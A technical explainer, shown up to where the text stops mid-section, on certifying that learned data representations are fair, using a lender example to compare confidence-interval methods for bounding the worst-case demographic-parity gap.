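# Certifying the Fairness of Learned Representations with Confidence Intervals

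## What does it mean to certify a representation as fair?

An organisation that holds data about people may share a learned representation of the data instead of the original records. A function fitted by machine learning turns each person's record into a new set of numbers, and other people train prediction models on those numbers. Fair representation learning is the attempt to fit that function so that the numbers contain little information about a person's demographic group, such as sex or marital status, but remain useful for prediction. Certifying a representation means putting an upper bound on how differently any model built on it can treat two groups, using a method that yields false bounds no more often than a chosen rate.

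### The parties

Suppose a lender's central data office holds loan applicants' incomes, job histories, addresses, payment records and sex. One team wants to predict who will repay a loan, another wants to pick customers for a higher credit limit, and next year some team will want a prediction that nobody has thought of yet. The office is the data producer. It trains an encoder, a function f that turns an applicant's record X into a representation Z, and releases Z but not X. The teams are the data consumers, and any classifier that a team trains on Z is a downstream model. Sex is the sensitive attribute S, coded 0 for women and 1 for men.

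Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) use a company of this kind as their running example in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*. They favor this arrangement largely because it reduces auditing. If every team trained on raw data, the leadership would have to audit every model separately, whereas with one released representation they only have to check that. The parties can also be separate organizations. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) imagine a credit bureau that prepares the data, a bank that makes the loans and a government authority that oversees fair use.

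Deleting the column for sex would not be enough, because a model can often predict sex from the other columns. McNamara and colleagues illustrate this problem with redlining, where a loan applicant's neighbourhood serves as a proxy for race or class. The encoder has to handle all such proxies at once.

The field began with *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which adopted a division of labour from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. An impartial party maps people to representations, and a vendor classifies them using only the representations. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from third parties whose objectives the producer of the representations does not know. All this work makes the producer responsible for fairness because the consumers who use the representations are numerous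 and care mainly about accuracy. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) aims for protection that holds even against consumers who set out to discriminate.

### The gap of one model and the worst case

The demographic-parity gap of a downstream model h is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

gap(h) = | Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 1) − Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 0) |

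Suppose the repayment team runs its model on 1,000 men and 800 women, and the model approves 420 of the men and 264 of the women. The rates are 42% and 33%, so the gap is 0.09. The credit-limit team, working from the same representation, has a model that selects 250 of the men and 184 of the women. That is 25% against 23%, a gap of 0.02. (Where the sensitive attribute has more than two values, the gap is the largest difference between any pair of groups.)

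Neither number limits how large the gap could be for another model. The office therefore trains a model solely to guess sex from Z. It labels 610 of the men and 376 of the women as male, a gap of 0.61 − 0.47 = 0.14. Any team could have built that model, and one built for an innocent purpose could accidentally produce a gap nearly as large. A better guesser might reach 0.20. Certification therefore concerns the worst-case gap, which is the largest gap that any downstream model could produce from the representation. This gap depends only on how differently the encoder distributes the two groups over the values of Z, which statisticians measure as total variation distance. The definition does not use outcome labels, so a bound on the worst-case gap also covers future prediction tasks that are not yet known.

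A measured gap, by contrast, is specific to the model that someone chose to train. McNamara and colleagues see a perverse incentive in this. A consumer who cares only about accuracy may prefer to test the representation with a weak learner, because a weak learner can exploit little in the representation and so makes it look fair.

Demographic parity is one of several fairness criteria, and it ignores whether predictions are correct. In an example from Zemel and colleagues, an employer could satisfy it by deliberately interviewing unqualified members of the protected group.

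A producer who wants useful representations sets the permitted worst-case gap, epsilon (ε), somewhat above zero, because forcing it to zero can cause prediction errors. Suppose 90% of the male applicants and 84% of the female applicants would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a gap of 0.06. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that if the office forces the gap to zero, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.06, the difference in their repayment rates. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) work out the best achievable trade-off between fairness and predictive signal, and find that keeping the same signal means giving up more fairness the further apart the groups' outcome rates are.

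### The formal target

The lender's office cannot compute the worst-case gap, because the gap is a fact about the whole population of applicants and the office has only a sample. It has to settle for a statement that holds with high probability. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, give the target a precise form. Write D for the sample and f_D for the encoder that the whole training and testing procedure releases when it runs on D. The procedure meets the target if

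Pr( worst-case gap of f_D > ε ) ≤ δ

where delta (δ) is the error probability and 1 − δ the confidence level. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the office accepts at most a 10% probability of releasing an encoder from which some model could produce a gap above ten percentage points.

The probability is only over the draw of D and any random numbers used in training. The population of applicants has a fixed distribution. Once trained, an encoder is a fixed function, and its worst-case gap is a fixed number that the office does not know. But a different 50,000 applicants in the files would have led to a different encoder and a different test result, and δ limits this variation.

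The condition takes its form from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), in which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues proposed it for machine learning in general. It applies to the algorithm rather than to any particular solution the algorithm returns. They first considered a more obvious condition, that the returned solution should be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but rejected it as meaningless for any particular solution, because a given solution is either safe or not, so the probability is 1 or 0. On their website, UMass' *AI Safety*, they explain that they require high probability instead of certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

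### What 90% confidence refers to

Suppose the office runs such a procedure at δ = 0.10 and obtains an encoder. The target means that if the office could draw 1,000 fresh samples of applicants and run the entire procedure on each, no more than about 100 of the runs would release an encoder with a worst-case gap above ε. It does not mean that the encoder the office obtained has a 90% chance of being fair, and the office cannot tell from the output whether its one run is among the failures.

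The same distinction applies to every confidence interval. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) define a 95% interval as one produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This rate is called coverage, and it is a property of the procedure, not of any single interval. Their simplest illustration is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two observations. It reports an interval containing every number if the first observation is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 50%, yet anyone who sees the reported interval knows whether it contains the true average. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability still applies to an interval once it has been computed, and wrote that the answer was "obviously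 in the negative".

Hardly anyone reads intervals this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all of them false. About 2% of them rejected all six statements, and experience made no meaningful difference. A lender's board or a regulator will probably do no better with a fairness certificate unless someone explains it.

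According to the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, computing the probability that this particular encoder is fair requires a prior distribution, meaning assumptions about which values were plausible before the data came in. The methods of fair representation learning that aim at the formal target above don't use a prior, so their guarantee concerns the long run, which a regulator would naturally care about. If 200 lenders each run a valid procedure once at δ = 0.10, the regulator should expect no more than 20 unfair encoders to be certified, on average. If 20 is too many, the remedy is a smaller δ.

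Some procedures can refuse to release an encoder. Luo and colleagues count a refusal as a fair outcome, which is reasonable because no downstream model can discriminate using a representation that was never released. But δ then limits the share of bad encoders among all runs, not among the runs that release one. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 runs end in refusal. At δ = 0.10, the target still permits 100 bad encoders, which would be a third of the 300 released. The difference is small when refusals are rare. Luo and colleagues' own method returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs on each of their three datasets, and at that rate at most 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, of the released encoders could be bad.

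### Held-out data and independent samples

The office needs to test the encoder on held-out data, meaning records that nobody has used to train or choose the encoder, or to train the model that predicts sex. An encoder learns partly from chance patterns in its training records, so it will hide sex better in those records than among new applicants. A bound computed on the training records can therefore be too low. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues set aside 10% of the training set for this purpose. With 50,000 applicants, the lender would train on 45,000 and test on 5,000. The encoder is fixed before the test, so the test only has to bound one unknown number, the encoder's worst-case gap.

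Choosing among encoders on the test data invalidates this guarantee. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm checks every candidate against the same data, each at error probability δ, and then picks one that passed, the probability of an unsafe choice can be as large as δ times the number of candidates. At δ = 0.10, five candidate encoders allow a probability of up to 0.5, and with ten or more the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

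The usual calculations also assume that the records are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every record comes from the same population, which must be the one the certificate covers. "Independent" means that one record carries no information about which others are in the sample. Records from married couples who apply together are not independent, nor are records from a person who applies three times in a year, and 5,000 such records contain less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. If a procedure treats them as unrelated, its bounds will be too tight, and its real coverage may fall below the stated 90%.

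### Reporting a bound or meeting a limit

Existing procedures fall into two kinds, according to who supplies the limit. The method of Jovanović and colleagues takes an encoder and a sample and computes a number T, with the property that

Pr( worst-case gap of f > T ) ≤ δ

Here the data determine the limit. The office might compute T = 0.17 for its encoder and then decide whether 0.17 is acceptable. Notation varies between papers, and Jovanović and colleagues write ε for the error probability. They also want the certificate to meet two requirements that are not in the formula. It should assume nothing about the distribution of the data or the type of model that consumers train, and on real data its bound should be below 1, since no gap can exceed 1 anyway.

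Luo and colleagues reverse the order by having the user choose both ε and δ first. The procedure then returns either an encoder that has passed a test at those values or the message "No Solution Found". The second outcome is necessary because a user may ask for a tiny gap with 99% confidence from only 200 records, and no valid procedure can return anything useful in that case.

A procedure that accepts the limit in advance suits a company whose regulator has fixed the permitted gap. An office that wants to know how good its encoder is learns more from a reported bound. The office can also use a valid bound to decide whether to release an encoder. It trains one encoder, computes T once on held-out data, and releases the encoder only if T is at most ε. This rule releases an encoder over the limit only if T falls below the encoder's true worst-case gap, which happens with probability at most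 δ. That guarantee no longer holds if the office gets 0.17, then keeps training replacements and testing them on the same 5,000 records until T drops below 0.10, because the held-out data has then become training data.

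## How is a confidence interval for the gap built from held-out data?

Suppose the lender has one trained downstream model and wants to know how large the model's demographic-parity gap could be among all applicants. Bounding the gap of every possible model is much harder, but some methods reduce that problem to bounding the gap of a single model. Luo and colleagues, for example, bound the gap of one adversary, which they assume is the worst possible model.

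### The steps

The office starts with held-out records, which must not have served to train the downstream model either. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they come from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The rest is short:

1. Run the model on every held-out record and note whether the prediction is positive (1) or not (0).
2. Separate the predictions by sex.
3. Compute each group's rate. If the model approves 540 men and 500 women, the rates are 0.54 and 0.50.
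4. Subtract one from the other, keeping the sign. The measured difference is 0.04.
5. Compute a lower limit c_l and an upper limit c_u for the true signed difference, each with error probability δ/2.
6. Report the larger of |c_l| and |c_u| as the upper bound on the gap.

Steps 5 and 6 are needed because the standard tools bound averages, and the signed difference between two rates is an average but its absolute value, the gap, is not. The gap is at most U exactly when the signed difference lies between −U and U. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, therefore replace the one condition with two and assign half of δ to each, so that both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Luo and colleagues do the same.

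Halving δ is more cautious than this purpose requires. If men truly have the higher rate, the reported bound can be too low only when c_u is too low. If women have the higher rate, only an error in c_l can make the bound too low. The chance of a false bound is therefore at most δ/2, and the office could give each limit the full δ. However, halving δ gives a valid interval for the signed difference, which the office can also use to see which group the model may favor. The calculations below therefore keep the halving, with δ = 0.10 and 0.05 for each limit.

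The office also has to decide how many records to hold out. Luo and colleagues hold out 10%, while Thomas and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, hold out 80% and choose their model with the other 20%. Holding out more records narrows the interval but leaves fewer to learn from.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The methods differ only in step 5. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, needs the fewest assumptions: the observations must be independent and must lie within a known range. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it for n values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

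true mean ≤ sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

If the values span a range of width b, the added term is b times as large. The same bound applies in the other direction and holds at every sample size.

There are two ways to apply this to a difference between groups. Luo and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both form pairs. They match each man with a woman and subtract her prediction from his, which gives 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. With 540 and 500 approvals, a random pairing would produce about 270 pairs of the first kind, 230 of the second and 500 of the third. Their average is 0.04, as it should be. The values run from −1 to 1, so the range is 2, and the inequality adds

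2 × √( ln(2/δ) / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.077

to the measured difference. The upper limit is 0.117. The lower limit is −0.037, so the office reports 0.117.

The other way leaves the groups separate. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a more general version, for a sum S of independent terms that each have their own range from aᵢ to bᵢ:

Pr( S − E[S] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² )

The difference between the two rates is a sum of this kind. Each of the n₁ men contributes either 0 or 1/n₁, and each of the n₀ women contributes either 0 or −1/n₀. The squared ranges add up to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 and solving for t gives

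t = √( (ln(2/δ) / 2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

For 1,000 people in each group, the margin is 0.055 and the upper bound falls to 0.095. This margin is smaller by a factor of √2, even though the data and the inequality are the same.

Pairing loosens the bound because the inequality doesn't use the fact that the two people in a pair are independent. It must hold for every distribution between −1 and 1, including the one with the largest variance, which puts half the probability at each end and has a variance of 1. The difference within a pair could have that distribution only if the model approved the man exactly when it rejected the woman. When the two people are independent, the variance of the difference is at most 0.5.

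Pairing also wastes data when the groups differ in size, because the number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller group. In the repayment example, with 1,000 men and 800 women, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm would leave out 200 men. Hoeffding's margin would be 0.087 for the 800 pairs and 0.058 for the full groups without pairing.

Pairing makes Hoeffding's inequality look looser than it is. Luo and colleagues tried the inequality and found it "overly conservative" for their datasets. One of these, the Adult census data, has about 41,000 records. Their splits leave about 2,460 for the test, of which about 817 belong to the smaller group. Hoeffding's margin on 817 pairs is about 0.086, so two of the four limits they tested, 0.04 and 0.08, can't be certified even if the measured gap is zero. Keeping the groups separate reduces the margin to about 0.052, which makes it possible to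 certify 0.08 but not 0.04, their strictest limit.

### The empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the model approves half of all applicants or one in fifty. Yet a rate near 2% varies much less from sample to sample than a rate near 50%. An older result, Bennett's inequality, exploits this but needs the true variance, which nobody knows. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance V. For n independent values between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

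true mean ≤ sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The proof uses half of δ for Bennett's inequality and the other half for the chance that the sample variance is misleadingly small, so the logarithm contains 2/δ instead of the 1/δ in Hoeffding's inequality. The last term is there because the variance is unknown. It shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the term before it, so it matters mainly in small samples.

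Pairs have a range of 2, which doubles the last term. Each limit has error probability 0.05, so the logarithm is ln 40, or about 3.69. In the example, the variance of the pairs is 500/1,000 − 0.04² ≈ 0.498. The two terms are then 0.061 and 0.017, and adding them to the mean of 0.04 gives an upper bound of 0.118.

This is slightly looser than Hoeffding's bound on the same pairs, but it would be tighter with more than about 1,060 pairs. When approval rates are near one half, however, the empirical Bernstein bound on pairs never becomes as tight as Hoeffding's bound on separate groups, because the variance is near its maximum. The empirical Bernstein bound is worth using when positive predictions are rare or nearly universal.

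### Clopper-Pearson intervals

A yes-or-no prediction has a known distribution. The number of approvals among n independent applicants is binomial, and only the approval rate is unknown. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses this directly. Its upper limit for the men is the rate at which a count of 540 or fewer would have exactly the chosen error probability. Its lower limit is the rate at which 540 or more would. Jovanović and colleagues, who use these intervals inside their certificate, write the limits as quantiles of a beta distribution. For k positive predictions among n people and an error probability of α at each end,

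lower limit = B(α; k, n − k + 1)
upper limit = B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

where B(q; v, w) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters v and w. Most statistical software has this function. The interval's coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size.

A single interval covers one rate, but the gap involves two. The simplest way to combine two intervals is with the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. The largest plausible difference is the men's upper limit minus the women's lower limit. To keep the error probability of this bound at 0.05, the office allows each of the two limits an error probability of 0.025. The men's interval then runs from 0.509 to 0.571 and the women's from 0.469 to 0.531. The upper bound on the gap is 0.571 − 0.469, or about 0.103 when calculated from the unrounded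 limits.

For a single group, the exact method gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. At the same error probability, it adds 0.031 to the men's rate, while Hoeffding's adds 0.043. The exact method does worse on the gap because it bounds each group separately and then subtracts one limit from the other. This allows for the men's rate being as far above its estimate as is plausible while the women's is as far below. Independent errors seldom coincide like that, and the general form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound on the gap because it accounts for this.

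Statisticians have therefore built exact intervals for the difference itself. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) notes that there is still no consensus method, and suggests exact unconditional tests for users who want more power. *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) proposes an interval that needs only the two sample sizes and the measured difference. An unconditional calculation considers every pair of true rates with a given difference, and rejects that difference only if the data would be surprising under all of them. In the lender's example, if the true difference is about 0.077 or more, the probability of measuring a difference of 0.04 or less is at most 5%, whatever the two rates are. An office that certifies one fixed model can thus get a bound well below 0.103, with a guarantee that holds at its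 actual sample size.

### Betting intervals

A newer family of intervals also works for any bounded values and adapts to their variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive them from a game. For each candidate mean m, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets against m on each observation in turn. After t observations X₁ to X_t the money has grown or shrunk to

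K_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m))

where each stake λᵢ may depend on earlier observations but not on later ones. If m is the true mean, the game is fair and the expected amount stays at 1, whatever the betting strategy. The probability of ever holding 1/α or more is then at most α. So if the bets against m do make that much money, the statistician can exclude m. The confidence interval consists of the values that remain.

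With the lender's pairs, the office can test the candidate m = 0.10 by betting a constant stake of 0.1, fixed in advance, that the true difference is smaller. Each of the 270 pairs in which the model approves only the man multiplies the money by 0.91. Each of the 500 equal pairs multiplies it by 1.01, and each of the 230 pairs in which the model approves only the woman multiplies it by 1.11. The final amount is about 34, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for an error probability of 0.05, so the office can exclude a difference of 0.10. The smallest value it can exclude with the same stake is about 0.095.

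That is much better than Hoeffding's 0.117 or the empirical Bernstein bound's 0.118 on the same pairs, and it equals Hoeffding on the separate groups. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas likewise found that betting roughly matched the older methods for yes-or-no data with a rate of one half, but had a large advantage for data with low variance and a lopsided distribution. They recommend stakes that adapt to the variance seen so far, which require no guess beforehand.

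One drawback is that the interval's endpoints have no formula and must be found by numerical search, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out. Another is that with adaptive stakes the result depends on the order of the records, so an office that reshuffled them until the bound dropped below its limit would lose the guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the money over many random orders instead.

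### Student's t and the bootstrap

All the methods so far keep their promise at any sample size. Student's t interval does so only if the average of the pair differences follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true in large samples. For m pairs with average D̄ and sample standard deviation s, the limits are

D̄ ± t × s / √m

where t is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example s is 0.706 and t is 1.646, so the margin is 0.037 and the upper bound 0.077. Luo and colleagues use this interval in their experiments. Whether the approximation is good enough for a certificate is a separate question, but the gain in width over Hoeffding is plain.

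The bootstrap avoids the normal assumption by resampling the data. The office draws 1,000 men at random from its 1,000 held-out men, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same for the women and computes the difference between the two rates. After several thousand repetitions, it takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of these differences as its limits. The upper limit is again about 0.077. The bootstrap doesn't require pairs and works for groups of unequal size, but the number of repetitions matters. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023), which compares bootstrap intervals with betting intervals, uses 200 repetitions, and with that many the 95th percentile would depend on only the ten largest differences.

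According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the popular toolkit Fairlearn supports bootstrap intervals for demographic parity, so many practitioners have access to them. These intervals can fail badly for small groups. If a model approves none of 50 women, every resample also contains no approvals, and the bootstrap treats the women's approval rate as zero. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that rate, at an error probability of 0.025, is 7.1%. The t formula has a related weakness because a sample with no approvals has zero variance.

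### Which intervals would certify a limit of 0.10?

The table gives the upper bounds at δ = 0.10 for the lender's model and a more selective model. The more selective model approves 50 of the men and 30 of the women, a measured gap of 0.02.

| Interval | Valid at every sample size | 540 and 500 approvals | 50 and 30 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t on pairs | No | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Bootstrap | No | 0.077 | 0.034 |
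| Hoeffding, groups separate | Yes | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Betting on pairs, constant stake of 0.1 | Yes | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Clopper-Pearson with a union bound | Yes | 0.103 | 0.045 |
| Hoeffding on pairs | Yes | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Empirical Bernstein on pairs | Yes | 0.118 | 0.061 |

With a permitted gap of 0.10, the office could certify the first model using t, the bootstrap, Hoeffding on separate groups or betting. It could not certify the model using the other three methods, because their intervals are too wide to rule out a gap above 0.10, though the true gap may still be smaller. Clopper-Pearson misses narrowly, and only because δ is halved. With the full δ for each limit of the difference, its bound would be 0.093.

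The methods rank differently for the selective model, so no single one is best for every model. Among the methods in the table that are valid at every sample size, Clopper-Pearson now gives the tightest bound, and the empirical Bernstein bound is much tighter than both versions of Hoeffding. An office with balanced approval rates and only a pocket calculator can use Hoeffding on separate groups. For rare outcomes, it should prefer Clopper-Pearson or an exact interval for the difference.

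The party computing the interval must choose which of the seven bounds to report before seeing the results. If it reports the smallest of the seven instead, the probability that the bound is false can exceed δ. For the same reason, it must not choose among encoders on the test data.

### How many records does a certificate need?

Hoeffding's formula for separate groups also gives the minimum size of the test. Suppose the groups are equal, with n people each, and the measured gap is exactly zero. The upper bound is then the margin alone, √(ln(2/δ)/n), and it is no larger than ε if

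n ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε²

At δ = 0.10, this means about 1,200 people per group for a permitted gap of 0.05, and about 30,000 per group for 0.01. An office that holds out a tenth of its data would need about 600,000 records to certify the smaller gap. Halving ε quadruples the required sample, while cutting δ from 0.10 to 0.01 increases it by only 77%.

If the measured gap is g instead of zero, the margin can be at most ε − g, so (ε − g)² replaces ε² in the formula. The lender's model, with a measured gap of 0.04, needs about 830 people per group for a limit of 0.10 and about 30,000 for a limit of 0.05.

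The figure of 1,200 is therefore a minimum, and too small in practice. With 1,200 people per group, a model passes only if its measured gap is exactly zero, which almost never happens even when there is no true gap. At approval rates near one half, the office would need about 3,350 people per group for a 90% chance that a model with no true gap passes at 0.05.

Unequal group sizes raise the total number of people needed, and the size of the smaller group limits how small a gap can be certified. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) as the number of people needed to estimate a single rate to within ε by Hoeffding's inequality, which is about 600 for ε = 0.05. A test that compares two groups needs at least that many people in each. With fewer than about 600 women, this method cannot certify a gap of 0.05, however many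 men the office adds.

When both groups have a rate of one half and the measured gap is zero, a Student's t interval requires about 540 people per group to bound the gap at 0.05 and about 13,500 to bound it at 0.01. These are a little under half the numbers Hoeffding's inequality requires.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the office does not know beforehand which two will differ most, so all the intervals have to hold at once and share the total error probability δ. For a yes-or-no model and K groups, the office can compute an upper and a lower limit for each group's rate, giving each of the 2K limits an error probability of δ/(2K). The bound on the gap is the highest upper limit minus the lowest lower limit.

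Luo and colleagues' construction has to cover more, because their adversary guesses which of the K groups a person belongs to. A data consumer could treat any one of these guesses as the positive prediction. They therefore need the probability of each guess s within each actual group j, which makes K² rates. Each rate receives an interval with error probability δ/K², or δ/(2K²) on each side. Writing c_u(s, j) and c_l(s, j) for the limits, the upper bound on the gap is

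max over s of [ max over j of c_u(s, j) − min over k of c_l(s, k) ]

To bound the gap from above, the method subtracts the lowest lower limit among the groups from the highest upper limit for each guess, then takes the largest difference across guesses. The total error probability is at most δ by a union bound over all 2K² limits.

The sensitive attribute in the Income dataset is marital status, which has five values. This requires 25 intervals with 50 limits, each with an error probability of 0.002 when δ is 0.10. If each group had 1,000 people, Hoeffding's inequality would add about 0.111 to the measured gap, compared with 0.055 for two groups. Dividing δ more finely widens the margin by a factor of about 1.44. The rest of the increase comes from bounding each rate separately and subtracting, as with Clopper-Pearson. For a fixed yes-or-no model, the office could instead bound the ten differences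 between pairs of groups directly, with δ/10 for each, which would reduce the margin to 0.073.

Small groups are a greater obstacle than the number of intervals. In the Income data, two of the five groups each make up about 2% of the records. The test set has roughly 11,700 records, so each of these groups has only about 230 people. Hoeffding's margin for a single rate is 0.115 at that size, and a comparison between the two small groups adds 0.23 to the gap the office measures. Student's t gives a somewhat smaller margin, about 0.095 for each rate near one half. Luo and colleagues tested limits from 0.16 to 0.48 on this dataset, compared with 0.04 to 0.16 on the two datasets where the attribute has two values.

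## What is the largest gap any downstream model could produce?

Data consumers could build an unlimited number of models, but the largest gap any of them could produce has an exact formula. We assume for now that the lender's office knows exactly how the encoder distributes men and women over the values of Z.

### The worst-case gap is a total variation distance

Take an encoder that gives every applicant one of four values:

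| Value of Z | Share of men | Share of women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 40% | 25% | +15 points |
| z₂ | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| z₃ | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
| z₄ | 10% | 25% | −15 points |

A downstream model receives only Z, so it must treat all applicants with the same value alike. Choosing a model therefore means choosing the set A of values that get a positive prediction. If P₁(A) is the share of men whose value lies in A, and P₀(A) the share of women, then

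gap(h) = | P₁(A) − P₀(A) |

The total variation distance between P₁ and P₀ is defined as the largest value of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| over all sets A. Every model corresponds to a set and vice versa, so the worst-case gap equals the total variation distance.

In the table, the best set for producing a gap contains the values that are more common among men, z₁ and z₂. It covers 70% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 0.20. The other two values give the same gap in the opposite direction, because each column adds up to 100%. The distance is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences:

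worst-case gap = ½ Σ | p₁(z) − p₀(z) | = ½ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20

For a representation with continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. Randomized decisions cannot increase the gap. If r(z) is the probability that a model approves an applicant with value z, the signed difference between the two groups' approval rates is Σ r(z)(p₁(z) − p₀(z)), which is largest when r(z) is 1 wherever p₁(z) − p₀(z) is positive and 0 elsewhere. With more than two groups, the worst-case gap is the largest total variation distance between any two of them.

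Luo and colleagues nevertheless rejected total variation as a basis for their method. They write in an appendix that they know of no function relating it to demographic parity, and conclude that it cannot bound the worst-case gap at a specific ε. This is a mistake, because the passage concerns the total variation between the two groups' distributions of predictions, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, had already shown that for yes-or-no predictions this distance equals the gap. They also note that the gap can never exceed the distance between the two groups' representations, because processing data cannot make the groups easier to tell apart. The worst model reaches that limit, so the missing function is the identity, and a permitted gap of 0.10 means a total variation distance of at most 0.10.

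The main obstacle is that the office has to estimate the distance from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the distance is hard to approximate accurately, and Luo and colleagues' representations of the Adult data have 50 dimensions.

### Guessing the group

The same number measures how well anyone can guess a person's group from Z. The balanced accuracy of a guesser is the average of two rates, the share of men it labels as men and the share of women it labels as women:

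BA(h) = ½ [ Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 1) + Pr(h(Z) = 0, given S = 0) ]

The second rate equals 1 − Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 0). Substituting this and rearranging gives

2 × BA(h) − 1 = Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 1) − Pr(h(Z) = 1, given S = 0)

The right-hand side is the gap with its sign. If it is negative, swapping the model's two outputs makes it positive without changing its size. Madras and colleagues use this swap to prove that no classifier's gap can exceed the value of 2 × BA − 1 for the best possible guesser, h*. The bound is exact, because h* is itself a model that a data consumer could use, with its guesses as decisions. So

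worst-case gap = 2 × BA(h*) − 1

The office's model for guessing sex labelled 61% of the men and 47% of the women as male. Its balanced accuracy was (0.61 + 0.53)/2 = 0.57, so the gap is again 2 × 0.57 − 1 = 0.14. In the four-value example, the best guesser correctly classifies 70% of the men and 50% of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.60 and the worst-case gap is 0.20.

This best guesser is called the optimal adversary. As Jovanović and colleagues describe, it compares two likelihoods, guessing "man" if the value z is at least as common among men as among women, p₁(z) ≥ p₀(z), and "woman" otherwise. In the table, it guesses "man" for z₁ and z₂. The sizes of the two groups don't affect the rule.

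### Why the most accurate guess can miss the gap

Group sizes do matter for plain accuracy, the share of all people whose group a model guesses correctly. Suppose group 1 makes up 30% of people, and a representation has two values, a and b. Value a goes to 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. There are two sensible rules:

| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess group 0 | 70% | 50% | 0 |
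| Guess group 1 at value a, group 0 at value b | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |

The worst-case gap is 0.20, but an adversary that maximizes accuracy chooses the first rule, which would lead the office to conclude that the representation contains no information about the group. The first rule is more accurate because group 0 is more than twice as large as group 1, so the error rate on group 0 affects accuracy more than twice as much.

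The adversary's estimated probabilities still contain the answer. Of all people, 18% are in group 1 with value a, and 28% are in group 0 with value a. Someone with value a therefore has a 39% chance of belonging to group 1, and someone with value b a 22% chance. A cut at 50% puts both values on the same side. A cut at the base rate of 30% separates them and finds the whole gap. This works for any representation, because by Bayes' rule

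Pr(S = 1, given z) ≥ Pr(S = 1) exactly when p₁(z) ≥ p₀(z)

The error can be much larger than in this example. Suppose all of group 1 and 45% of group 0 receive value a. Always guessing group 0 is still the most accurate rule, at 70%, compared with 68.5% for guessing group 1 whenever the value is a. But the worst-case gap is 0.55. In the Adult data, women are about a third of the records, so an adversary that maximizes accuracy guesses "woman" only at values at least twice as common among women as among men.

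There are two simple remedies. One is to train the adversary on an objective that averages its errors within each group before adding the averages, as Madras and colleagues do. The other is to train it to estimate probabilities and then threshold them at the base rate, which finds the worst-case gap if the probabilities are accurate.

Neither remedy helps if the adversary is too weak or its training fails. Any actual adversary gives only a lower bound on the worst-case gap. For example, *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) examined representations from which a trained classifier could not predict the sensitive attribute. After a standard rescaling of the representations, a model no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict the attribute.

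### The gap as a covariance

Luo and colleagues express the gap of a yes-or-no model in another way:

gap(h) = | Cov(h(Z), S) | / Var(S)

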